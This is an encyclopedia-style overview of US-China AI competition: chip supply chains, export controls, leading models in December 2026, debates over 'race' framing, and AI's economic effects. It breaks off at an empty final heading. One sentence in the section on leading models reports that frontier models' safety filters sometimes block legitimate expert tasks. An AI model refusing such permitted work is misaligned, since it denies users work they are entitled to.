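# Great-power competition over AI and the position of the United States in commercial and government AI development

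## The states, companies and technology involved

Great-power competition over artificial intelligence is the contest among governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, for the economic and military advantages they expect from the most capable AI. Private companies do most of the building, whereas state programmes produced the atomic bomb and the first space rockets. The American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google finance, train and sell most of the leading models. The US government buys some of their services, decides which chips may be exported and pays for a small part of the work. China's leading developers are also companies, though the Chinese state steers capital towards them more openly. President Donald Trump presented an AI plan titled "Winning the Race" in 2025, in a speech that described "a fast-paced competition to build and define this groundbreaking technology"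 (quoted in Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

### How a frontier system is made

A frontier system is an AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the software that runs them. Training sets the numbers. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, a program hides the next word in a passage of text, computes the model's guess and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this over a significant share of all the text on the internet. Training a recent frontier model takes about 10^26 simple calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky's guide for the research group Epoch AI. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, finishing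 them would take some 400 million years.

Training and running AI models requires compute, a term for both the specialised chips and the work those chips can do. The two meanings matter in politics because a company that cannot buy chips may still rent compute in another country.

No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia, a Californian company, designed the chips that provided more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design their own. All except Huawei send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has most of its plants in Taiwan and is now investing heavily in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto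 silicon. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive and comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In the last step, called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the memory and processor. Memory and packaging were already scarce in 2025, when Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both by value. Even a rich government cannot simply order more chips, because every supplier in the chain has to expand at about the same pace.

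A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, and Nvidia's H100, the flagship of 2022, cost $34,000 each at release. The chips are housed in data centres, warehouses of computers that need unusual amounts of power and cooling. A single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips is a little over two metres tall and uses as much electricity as a hundred American homes, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates fixed to the hardware. The cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calls the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project somewhat inapt because nobody can keep a building programme of this size secret.

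OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, costs $32 billion to build and equip, and the work takes a few thousand builders about two years. The $32 billion is capital spending, which means money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply, rather than on wages or electricity bills. According to Epoch AI, Google fills its data centres with chips it designs itself and Amazon does the same at some of its sites, while Meta, Microsoft and xAI mainly buy from Nvidia.

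Electricity supply determines where AI data centres are built. One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and runs day and night. Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that American AI data centres would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States, 2.5% in China, 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. Smaller countries can still host a few very large sites, but a build-out on the American scale would take up much of their power supply. Distance from users hardly matters, because a model takes far longer to generate an answer than a cable takes to carry it across an ocean, so a data centre in the Gulf can serve users in Europe or India.

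Companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on the final training run, Ostrovsky reports from Epoch AI's research. After the final run, developers train the model further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks, a stage they call post-training. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, made its Kimi K3.1 Pro this way from a model it had released only in July 2026. The new training covered hundreds of fields of work, 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* for the Chinese technology site ITHome.

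Serving a model to customers takes further computing power, around 100 trillion calculations for a typical chatbot request, so a shortage of chips puts a country at a disadvantage in both training and serving models. Companies sell access by subscription or by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. It also sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards against misuse. Organisations must apply to the company for that version and have an approved purpose in cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

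Fable is a closed model, which means its weights stay on servers that Anthropic owns or rents, and the company can cut off a user. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and adapt its trained parameters, and no government can recall the file once it has spread. Its 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 5.6 terabytes in their usual format and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, as 问舟 points out. This is far beyond what a home computer can run, so users still depend on somebody's data centre.

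### Export controls

Export controls bar the sale of a technology to foreign buyers or require a license for it. The United States can apply them to AI because its own companies and those of its allies make up so much of the supply chain. American rules also bind foreign manufacturers that use American tools and designs, and the United States used them to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei's AI chips are now made in a separate supply chain and made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025.

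The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls on China. They covered advanced AI chips broadly from October 2022 and became stricter in 2023. In April 2025 Washington extended them to the H20, a chip that Nvidia was selling specifically to Chinese customers, but it partly relaxed the controls later that year. Allied governments restrict exports of the machines and components that China finds hardest to make itself, including ASML's. Some chips still get through, and Epoch AI estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country, but the range is so wide that any precise figure for Chinese compute is doubtful.

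### What each group of states has and lacks

The United States has the strongest models, the dominant chip designers and the companies with the most to spend on data centres. It relies on Taiwan to manufacture the chips, and many of its best researchers come from abroad. Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry, told Ostrovsky that energy is the input in which the country is "least competitive".

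China has the energy and researchers to develop AI but lacks advanced chips. It has produced more energy than the United States every year since 2010, and it trains far more of the researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, though many of them go on to work in America. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

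Russia is a minor power in AI, despite being a great power in nuclear arms. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex train models, but neither has a frontier system. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions have reduced its supply of chips and many engineers have left the country.

The Gulf oil states involved are the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. They have state investment funds, cheap energy and empty land, which are much of what a data centre needs. But they have few homegrown researchers and need American permission to buy the best chips. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among the first backers of Stargate, the venture behind the Abilene campus.

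The other Western democracies are a loose group that includes Britain, Canada, the members of the European Union, and Japan and South Korea, which belong more by alliance than geography. Some supply irreplaceable parts of the AI supply chain, such as ASML's chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips. They have less capital and spare electricity than the United States and China, and none has a company that competes at the very top. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Taiwan doesn't fit neatly into any of the groups. It is a democracy that China claims as its territory, it has no defence treaty with the United States, and both countries need the chips it makes.

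### The leading companies and their models in December 2026

Three American companies make the highest-ranked AI models. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them. The order depends on the test, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) puts Astra ahead of Fable on 206 very hard tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity. Both models lose points on these tasks because their safety filters sometimes block the work. Each company also sells cheaper models for everyday use, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented on 18 November. The other large American developers are Meta, whose recent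 models include Muse Wonder and Muse Ember, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok.

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best one on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models. The best American one was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. Until Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led Artificial Analysis's (2026) ranking of open-weight models. Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and the phone maker Xiaomi makes the strong MiMo-V2.6-Pro. These comparisons cover only released models, and any of the companies may have something better in-house.

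### Turning points

- July 2017: China's State Council issued a national AI plan with the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- March 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI, a panel that Congress had created and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in its final report that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era.
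- October 2022: The United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them. Ostrovsky dates the ban on the chips themselves to 2023, but that was the year in which Washington tightened a rule already in force.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek, then little known, released its R1 model on the day of Trump's second inauguration. Industry observers called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled Americans in 1957.
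- July 2025: The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan.
- September 2026: Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington for three days. Xi urged safeguards on AI and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported, but the meeting brought no major breakthrough.
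- November 2026: The two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week Trump rejected global regulation of the technology, in the account of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

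## Race, arms race and long-term rivalry: three descriptions of the competition

The title of Trump's 2025 plan, "Winning the Race", makes sense only if the competition has an end and somebody can come first. Others describe an AI arms race, or see the United States and China as rivals who will compete for decades. The choice of words affects policy. A government that expects the race to end has reason to spend heavily and tolerate risks to finish early, while one that expects decades of rivalry has more reason to worry about its power grid and universities.

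An arms race is a reciprocal military build-up, in which each state adds weapons because the other has added them. Heavy military spending alone doesn't qualify, since a state may be arming for some other reason. A technology race has a finish line, meaning an achievement that every competitor would recognise, and a prize that goes mostly to whoever gets there first. It also needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, a condition that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes from a critic of the race story. Most of the argument about China is over whether it is trying to win. A long-term rivalry has neither a finish line nor a single prize. States compete on many fronts at once, the leader can change, and both sides may end up richer than they began.

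### Nuclear weapons, the Moon and electricity

The nuclear build-up of the Cold War is the standard example of an arms race. The American stockpile passed 30,000 warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one reached about 40,000 in the 1980s, but reaching those totals did not let either side claim victory. Before 1945, by contrast, the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, believed they were in a technology race with Germany, with a working bomb as the finish line. Germany had in fact shelved any crash effort in 1942, so the project had no real competitor for most of its duration.

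The Moon landing comes closest to a pure technology race. President Kennedy set the finish line in 1961, Apollo 11 crossed it in July 1969, and the contest wound down afterwards. Even in this case, the Soviet leadership did not approve a landing of its own until 1964. The prize was mostly prestige. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes the wider space race as looser, with each side trying to outdo the other's latest achievement to show that it had the better programme.

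Electrification was a long-term rivalry. Michael Faraday discovered the principle of the generator in London in 1831, but American and German manufacturers later built the largest electrical industries. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1900 and more than half by 1920. Countries that came late still got electric light, and there was no definite moment at which any country won.

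The AI competition has elements of a race, an arms race and a long-term rivalry. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and American defence officials cited China to justify the increase. China's armed forces also want AI for attack and defence, so the two countries have at least begun a reciprocal build-up.

Whether AI is a technology race depends on whether it has a finish line. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go far beyond that. The prize would be a decisive strategic advantage, a margin of power large enough to dominate all rivals. But the paper also mentions a few writers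 who think AGI has already arrived. Others place it decades away, and this disagreement makes AGI a poor finish line compared with a Moon landing.

Without a prize for the winner, the competition looks more like electrification. The best models change every few months, so a lead in model quality resembles market share, which a company can gain and lose within months. The Lowy Institute's *Is the Development of AI Really a 'Race'?* (2026) argues that whether AI is a race depends on whether one thinks the two countries are in an existential struggle. People who talk of victory also mean different things by it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military victory from an economic one, which would be closer to securing oil than to building nuclear weapons.

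### Why scholars keep "arms race" for weapons

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Even these scholars tended to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology whose gains come from use across many industries, while a warhead is only a weapon. If a Chinese hospital buys software that reads X-rays, for example, the United States is no less safe and has no cause to respond.

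Critics of the nuclear comparison add that private companies do much of the research and that AI is hard to detect. An arms race requires each side to have some idea of what the other is adding to its arsenal. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the images don't show whether its models are used for advertising or military targeting.

The same scholars accept "arms race" for military uses such as autonomous weapons, where states are plainly building up arms and their opponents have good reason to respond. Many of them use "technology race" for everything else. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) that combines features of both. It includes the security dilemma from the nuclear case, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. It also includes the uncertainty and first-mover advantage found in patent races between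 companies. The combination is useful because a state may fear a rival's commercial AI model without knowing whether it will ever have a military use. That uncertainty can also make almost any civilian advance look like a threat.

### Who introduced the race description and who uses it

"Arms race" was the earliest of the three descriptions, and it first referred to weapons. In 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter warning that autonomous weapons would start one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of losing a national race to 2017, when China's State Council published its AI plan. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS then ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic comparing the new contest to the space race. In the same year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan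 Project" as he sought billions of dollars in public money for the company. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

In 2018 two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race was risky even if nobody was racing, because it encouraged developers to hurry and governments to see one another as threats. The British investor Ian Hogarth, who published the essay "AI Nationalism" a few months later, expected the competition to come whatever people called it. He predicted that machine learning would change economies and armies so much that states would protect national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for researchers. The essay uses the words "arms race", but it mostly forecasts industrial policy, which fits the description of a long-term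 rivalry.

The U.S. government took up the idea over the next few years. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI asked for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials behind the export controls of October 2022. By 2023 some members of the Biden administration saw AGI as the finish line. They expected it to arrive soon and suddenly, and believed that the first country to have it would stay on top. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

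The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed its meaning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". That is a goal for market share, which no single day could settle, so Sacks was describing a long-term rivalry. The difference matters a great deal for chip exports. Selling Nvidia's chips to China helps China compete if the goal is to reach AGI first, but each sale is progress if the goal is for everyone to use American technology. Nvidia makes roughly the second argument.

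In September 2026 Trump described the competition with the words "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two months later the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, quoted him sounding less certain: "It may be too super." ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. Federal statements about a race for super intelligence are now harder to interpret, because they may refer to ordinary AI such as chatbots.

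Company leaders have mostly cited the race to argue for lighter rules. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules on training data. In August 2026 Zuckerberg was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

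Dario Amodei of Anthropic, however, uses the argument to ask for stricter rules, in the form of tighter export controls. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. The language also has support in both parties, and lawmakers at a June 2026 hearing agreed on the need to keep the American lead, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, a critical account, says the "arms race" label helps American AI firms by bringing them the patronage of their own government and possibly of others.

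### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how technology companies used the story of a race with China to seek military contracts, looser regulation and, in some cases, export controls. In a separate book chapter, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

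One of the four authors also wrote the Transformer article, which lays out much of their evidence. The article even names Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed and is now Transformer's main funder, among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. But the history of lobbying shows only who gained from the story. A company can profit from a true claim, so the case has to rest on what China says and does.

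Chinese official documents mostly name goals other than AGI or superintelligence. The 2017 plan set a 2030 target for AI innovation. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

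Outside observers interpret the policy similarly. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want a general-purpose technology that will help many sectors. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials intent on wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Xi also seeks influence abroad, a goal with no obvious finish line. In July 2026 he promoted open-source technology and presented Beijing as the champion of a new global AI order, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026).

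Translation complicates these descriptions because the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". When the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for its development in 2023, some Americans took this to mean that China had entered the race. A few months later, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily explained that the term meant systems able to do several tasks, in contrast to specialised ones, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. The industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI" projects whose data centres would have only 1,024 chips, and listed these projects alongside the metaverse.

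Spending supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. When Chan testified, Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. American export controls and scarce capital would produce a gap like that even if Beijing badly wanted AGI. The government's handling of the chips it could get is stronger evidence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, Beijing limited imports to favour its own chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years and cared about being first would probably have taken every chip on offer. In 2024, Chinese companies and local governments also spread their new chips across many small, often underused clusters rather than pooling them for one large training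 run.

China's crash programme is for making chips. Chan calls it "Manhattan Project-like" and says that American controls accelerated it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American restrictions and Chinese responses reinforce each other. This resembles an arms race because each side is reacting to the other, though China is building up an industry rather than weapons.

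The reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues begins with statements by the heads of Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. These men lead some of China's strongest developers, so at least some people in China want to build AGI or superintelligence.

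Some analysts think the Chinese state also wants AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* says that the two countries are in a race to AGI and that China's national government shares the goal. The fullest version of the argument is Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025. It notes that the 2017 plan already listed general AI models among its research topics and that Xi urged the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". It also argues that Beijing expects AGI and wide adoption of AI to help each other, rather than treating them as alternatives.

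The Jamestown Foundation's evidence that China is pursuing AGI is strongest at the local level. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures in 2023 for exploring new paths to AGI, and Shanghai started its own programme in 2025. The argument about national policy relies on inference. The foundation describes the capabilities that the AI+ document calls for as "AGI-adjacent", and Xi's line about winning the advantage could apply to other technologies, such as batteries. Some Chinese researchers who want AGI also have a different goal in mind from the American one. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, doubts that ever larger language models will produce AGI and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

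On balance, the documents and the handling of chips support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese government up to 2026, but the founders' statements are evidence against applying it to Chinese companies. The US government and American companies also differ. Rendall and colleagues argue that the US government, which has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that there is a race to AGI, but that it is among American companies.

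Describing the competition as a race may help to change countries' intentions. The Soviet Union joined the race to the Moon three years late, and Rendall and colleagues think China may likewise feel compelled to start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already is. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, had made it much harder to argue for safety measures in China.

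ChinaTalk, which judged in April 2025 that the sceptics had the better case, suggested it would change its mind if the government or major investors concentrated resources while their public tone shifted. The tone has begun to shift. jacquesthibs reports that by November 2026 Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and other Chinese laboratories were talking openly about AI that improves itself. That month the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. The warning is hard to read as a sign in either direction, because it is cautious but also suggests that people close to the leadership now take the possibility seriously.

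## The argument that AI leadership brings economic power

People who disagree about whether AI is a race mostly agree that it could make some countries much richer than others. The argument that AI leadership brings economic power has three premises: AI will greatly raise output, the country with the best systems will keep most of the gain, and that wealth will give the country more power. The US government's Council of Economic Advisers makes a version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The title refers to the period when industrialising countries moved ahead of the rest of the world economically, and the White House considers whether AI could cause a second divergence in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to CADE's summary, *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*, the council expects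 the United States to benefit most if current trends continue, but stresses that the outcome is uncertain.

The historical comparison supports only part of the argument. Britain industrialised first, but the American economy was larger by the 1870s. The countries that fell far behind were the ones that didn't industrialise. This history is a reason to worry about failing to use AI, but a much weaker reason to think that whoever builds the best AI will stay ahead.

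### How much AI could add to output

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years, one of the lowest well-known estimates. He started with the roughly 20% of work tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI could affect. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks, and multiplied that share by an average cost saving of 14.4%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would make American output 1.5% higher by 2035.

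Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that widespread adoption could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, or about 16% after ten years. Anthropic arrived at 1.8 points a year in November 2025 by having Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would take with and without AI. That method leaves out the time people spend checking the answers. Acemoglu's figure isn't strictly comparable with these two because he excludes gains from giving workers more equipment, but that explains only a little of the gap.

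Some forecasts are far higher. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that growth of 30% a year was plausible if AI could replace human labour almost everywhere, including in research.

The estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how many tasks AI will do and how soon companies will hand them over. Acemoglu took his figure for cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, and his 23% figure from a study of computer vision. Models have improved so much since then that his result now looks too low. The high estimates are weak because they mostly assume wide adoption instead of predicting it.

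The 1.3% figure that AI News quotes from the White House paper measures how much AI investment raised American GDP in the first half of 2025. Building data centres adds to GDP even if they never prove useful.

### Leading industries or widespread use

The view that the builder keeps most of the gain resembles the older "leading sector" theory of how great powers rise, in which a country dominates a new, fast-growing industry, collects monopoly profits from it and overtakes its rivals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case for AI. It ranks the intelligence of a country's models above domestic adoption, sales abroad and political stability, partly because better models attract more users. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such models and wants tighter export controls on China, but it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to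 use faster.

Inventors have usually kept little of the value of their inventions. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. AI companies might keep a larger share because few firms can afford the compute. But cheap open-weight models that are only months behind the best limit what these companies can charge.

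Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers the main alternative in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, whether or not they invented it. The gains take decades, because companies have to reorganise their work and find people who understand the technology. The countries that spread a technology fastest have what Ding calls skill infrastructure, schools and training that produce many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Britain had mechanics' institutes with evening lectures in the first industrial revolution, and the United States had computer science degrees in the third.

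Japan is his most useful case because the older theory predicted the wrong result. By the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Japan's income per person peaked in the early 1990s at around 85% of the American level. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had more people trained in software. Japan's service companies changed much less. American productivity grew quickly in the later 1990s, and Japan never caught up.

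Some reviewers in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, criticize the case. David Kang points to Japan's smaller population and its governments' reluctance to reform an economy that grew by under 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that Japan's total output had reached 71% of America's, so the challenge was real. His reply answers Kang's point about population better than the one about reform. Japan also had a property crash and a banking crisis in the 1990s, and one country's stagnation can't show how much the slow spread of computers contributed to it. Ding partly addresses this objection by also testing the theory statistically on a larger group of countries.

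AI could break the pattern by supplying the skill that Ding considers scarce. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AI agent can itself write the software that connects it to a company's records. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in their review whether AI might become the main driver of its own spread. If it did, the country with the best models could also become the fastest to adopt them, and both theories would predict the same winner.

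Ding answers with an experiment at OpenAI, which he discusses in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. Three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and their main job became designing the AI agents' working environment and monitoring the results. Ding expects such changes to take far longer across a whole economy. He is probably right about large organisations, but the example also supports his critics' case. If three people can build a product this way, a company short of programmers may not need to wait for universities to train more.

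Daniel Drezner makes the more practical objection that historians can recognise a general-purpose technology afterwards, but a government has to decide which ones to back decades before the gains arrive. Ding points to methods that use patents to measure how many fields draw on a technology. These may help identify AI as a candidate, but a government can't use them to predict how long the gains will take.

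### American models and China's AI+ programme

American companies have focused mainly on making their models more capable, which they expect will attract customers. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, cites a Rhodium Group estimate that they spent about ten times as much on data centres as Chinese companies in 2025. The federal government also wants wider adoption, but it relies mostly on removing rules that it thinks stand in the way.

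China's AI+ programme starts with the places where AI will be used, such as factories, laboratories, hospitals and government offices. The State Council's August 2025 plan calls for a penetration rate above 70% for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, although Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* gives 2029 as the date for the 90% target. The plan doesn't clearly define penetration, so officials will have some freedom to declare success.

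China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, as Martin Chorzempa notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In it, the government promises cheaper compute for small companies, trial sites for new applications and more datasets for particular industries. Regulation can also help. Angela Zhang writes in the same forum that robotaxis had expanded to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American companies had permission to operate commercially in six.

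If Ding's theory is right, China has chosen the better target. But he thinks the United States is more likely to reach it, because American companies have generally been quicker to adopt digital technology and have a broader supply of engineers. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University points out that more of China's scientific breakthroughs come from state universities and institutes than in the United States, and that companies often struggle to turn them into products.

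### What the adoption figures measure

Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China and 28.3% in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warns that Microsoft's coverage of China was weaker. A Chinese government-backed count found 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, or about 36% of the population. The two estimates for China fall on either side of the U.S. figure, so they don't settle which country is ahead. They also don't separate heavy users, such as engineers who work with AI all day, from occasional ones, such as students who ask it one question.

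Company surveys can also make a country look like an early or a late adopter, depending on who is surveyed and how adoption is measured. In 2024 the software company SAS found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but that the United States led by 24% to 19% in full implementation. SAS surveyed decision-makers who already knew something about the subject. The US Census Bureau, which surveys ordinary businesses of every size, found that only about one in ten used AI in the autumn of 2025.

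The clearest American advantage is in cloud computing, which lets a company rent software and computing power instead of maintaining its own. DigiChina's forum gives utilisation rates of about 60% in the United States and 28% in China, using data from a Chinese state-backed think tank. Many Chinese state-owned companies and government agencies keep their own servers. Ding treats low cloud use as a sign that China will be slow to adopt AI too. This sign is reasonable but imperfect, because cloud statistics don't count companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

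China installed far more industrial robots than the United States in 2024, but roughly the same number per factory worker. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new robots in Chinese factories that year, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in American factories. China has over 100 million factory workers and the United States about 13 million. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and use little or no AI. Humanoid robots depend much more on AI, but they are still rare. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree made more than 5,000 in 2025, Chan reports, and carmakers were only experimenting with them on assembly lines.

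Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from around 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to BOFIT. American factories took two decades to switch mostly to electric motors, so AI is reaching users faster than electricity did. But token counts are a poor measure of productivity, because an agent that fails at a task and tries ten more times uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once.

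### Whether open models and factories reinforce each other

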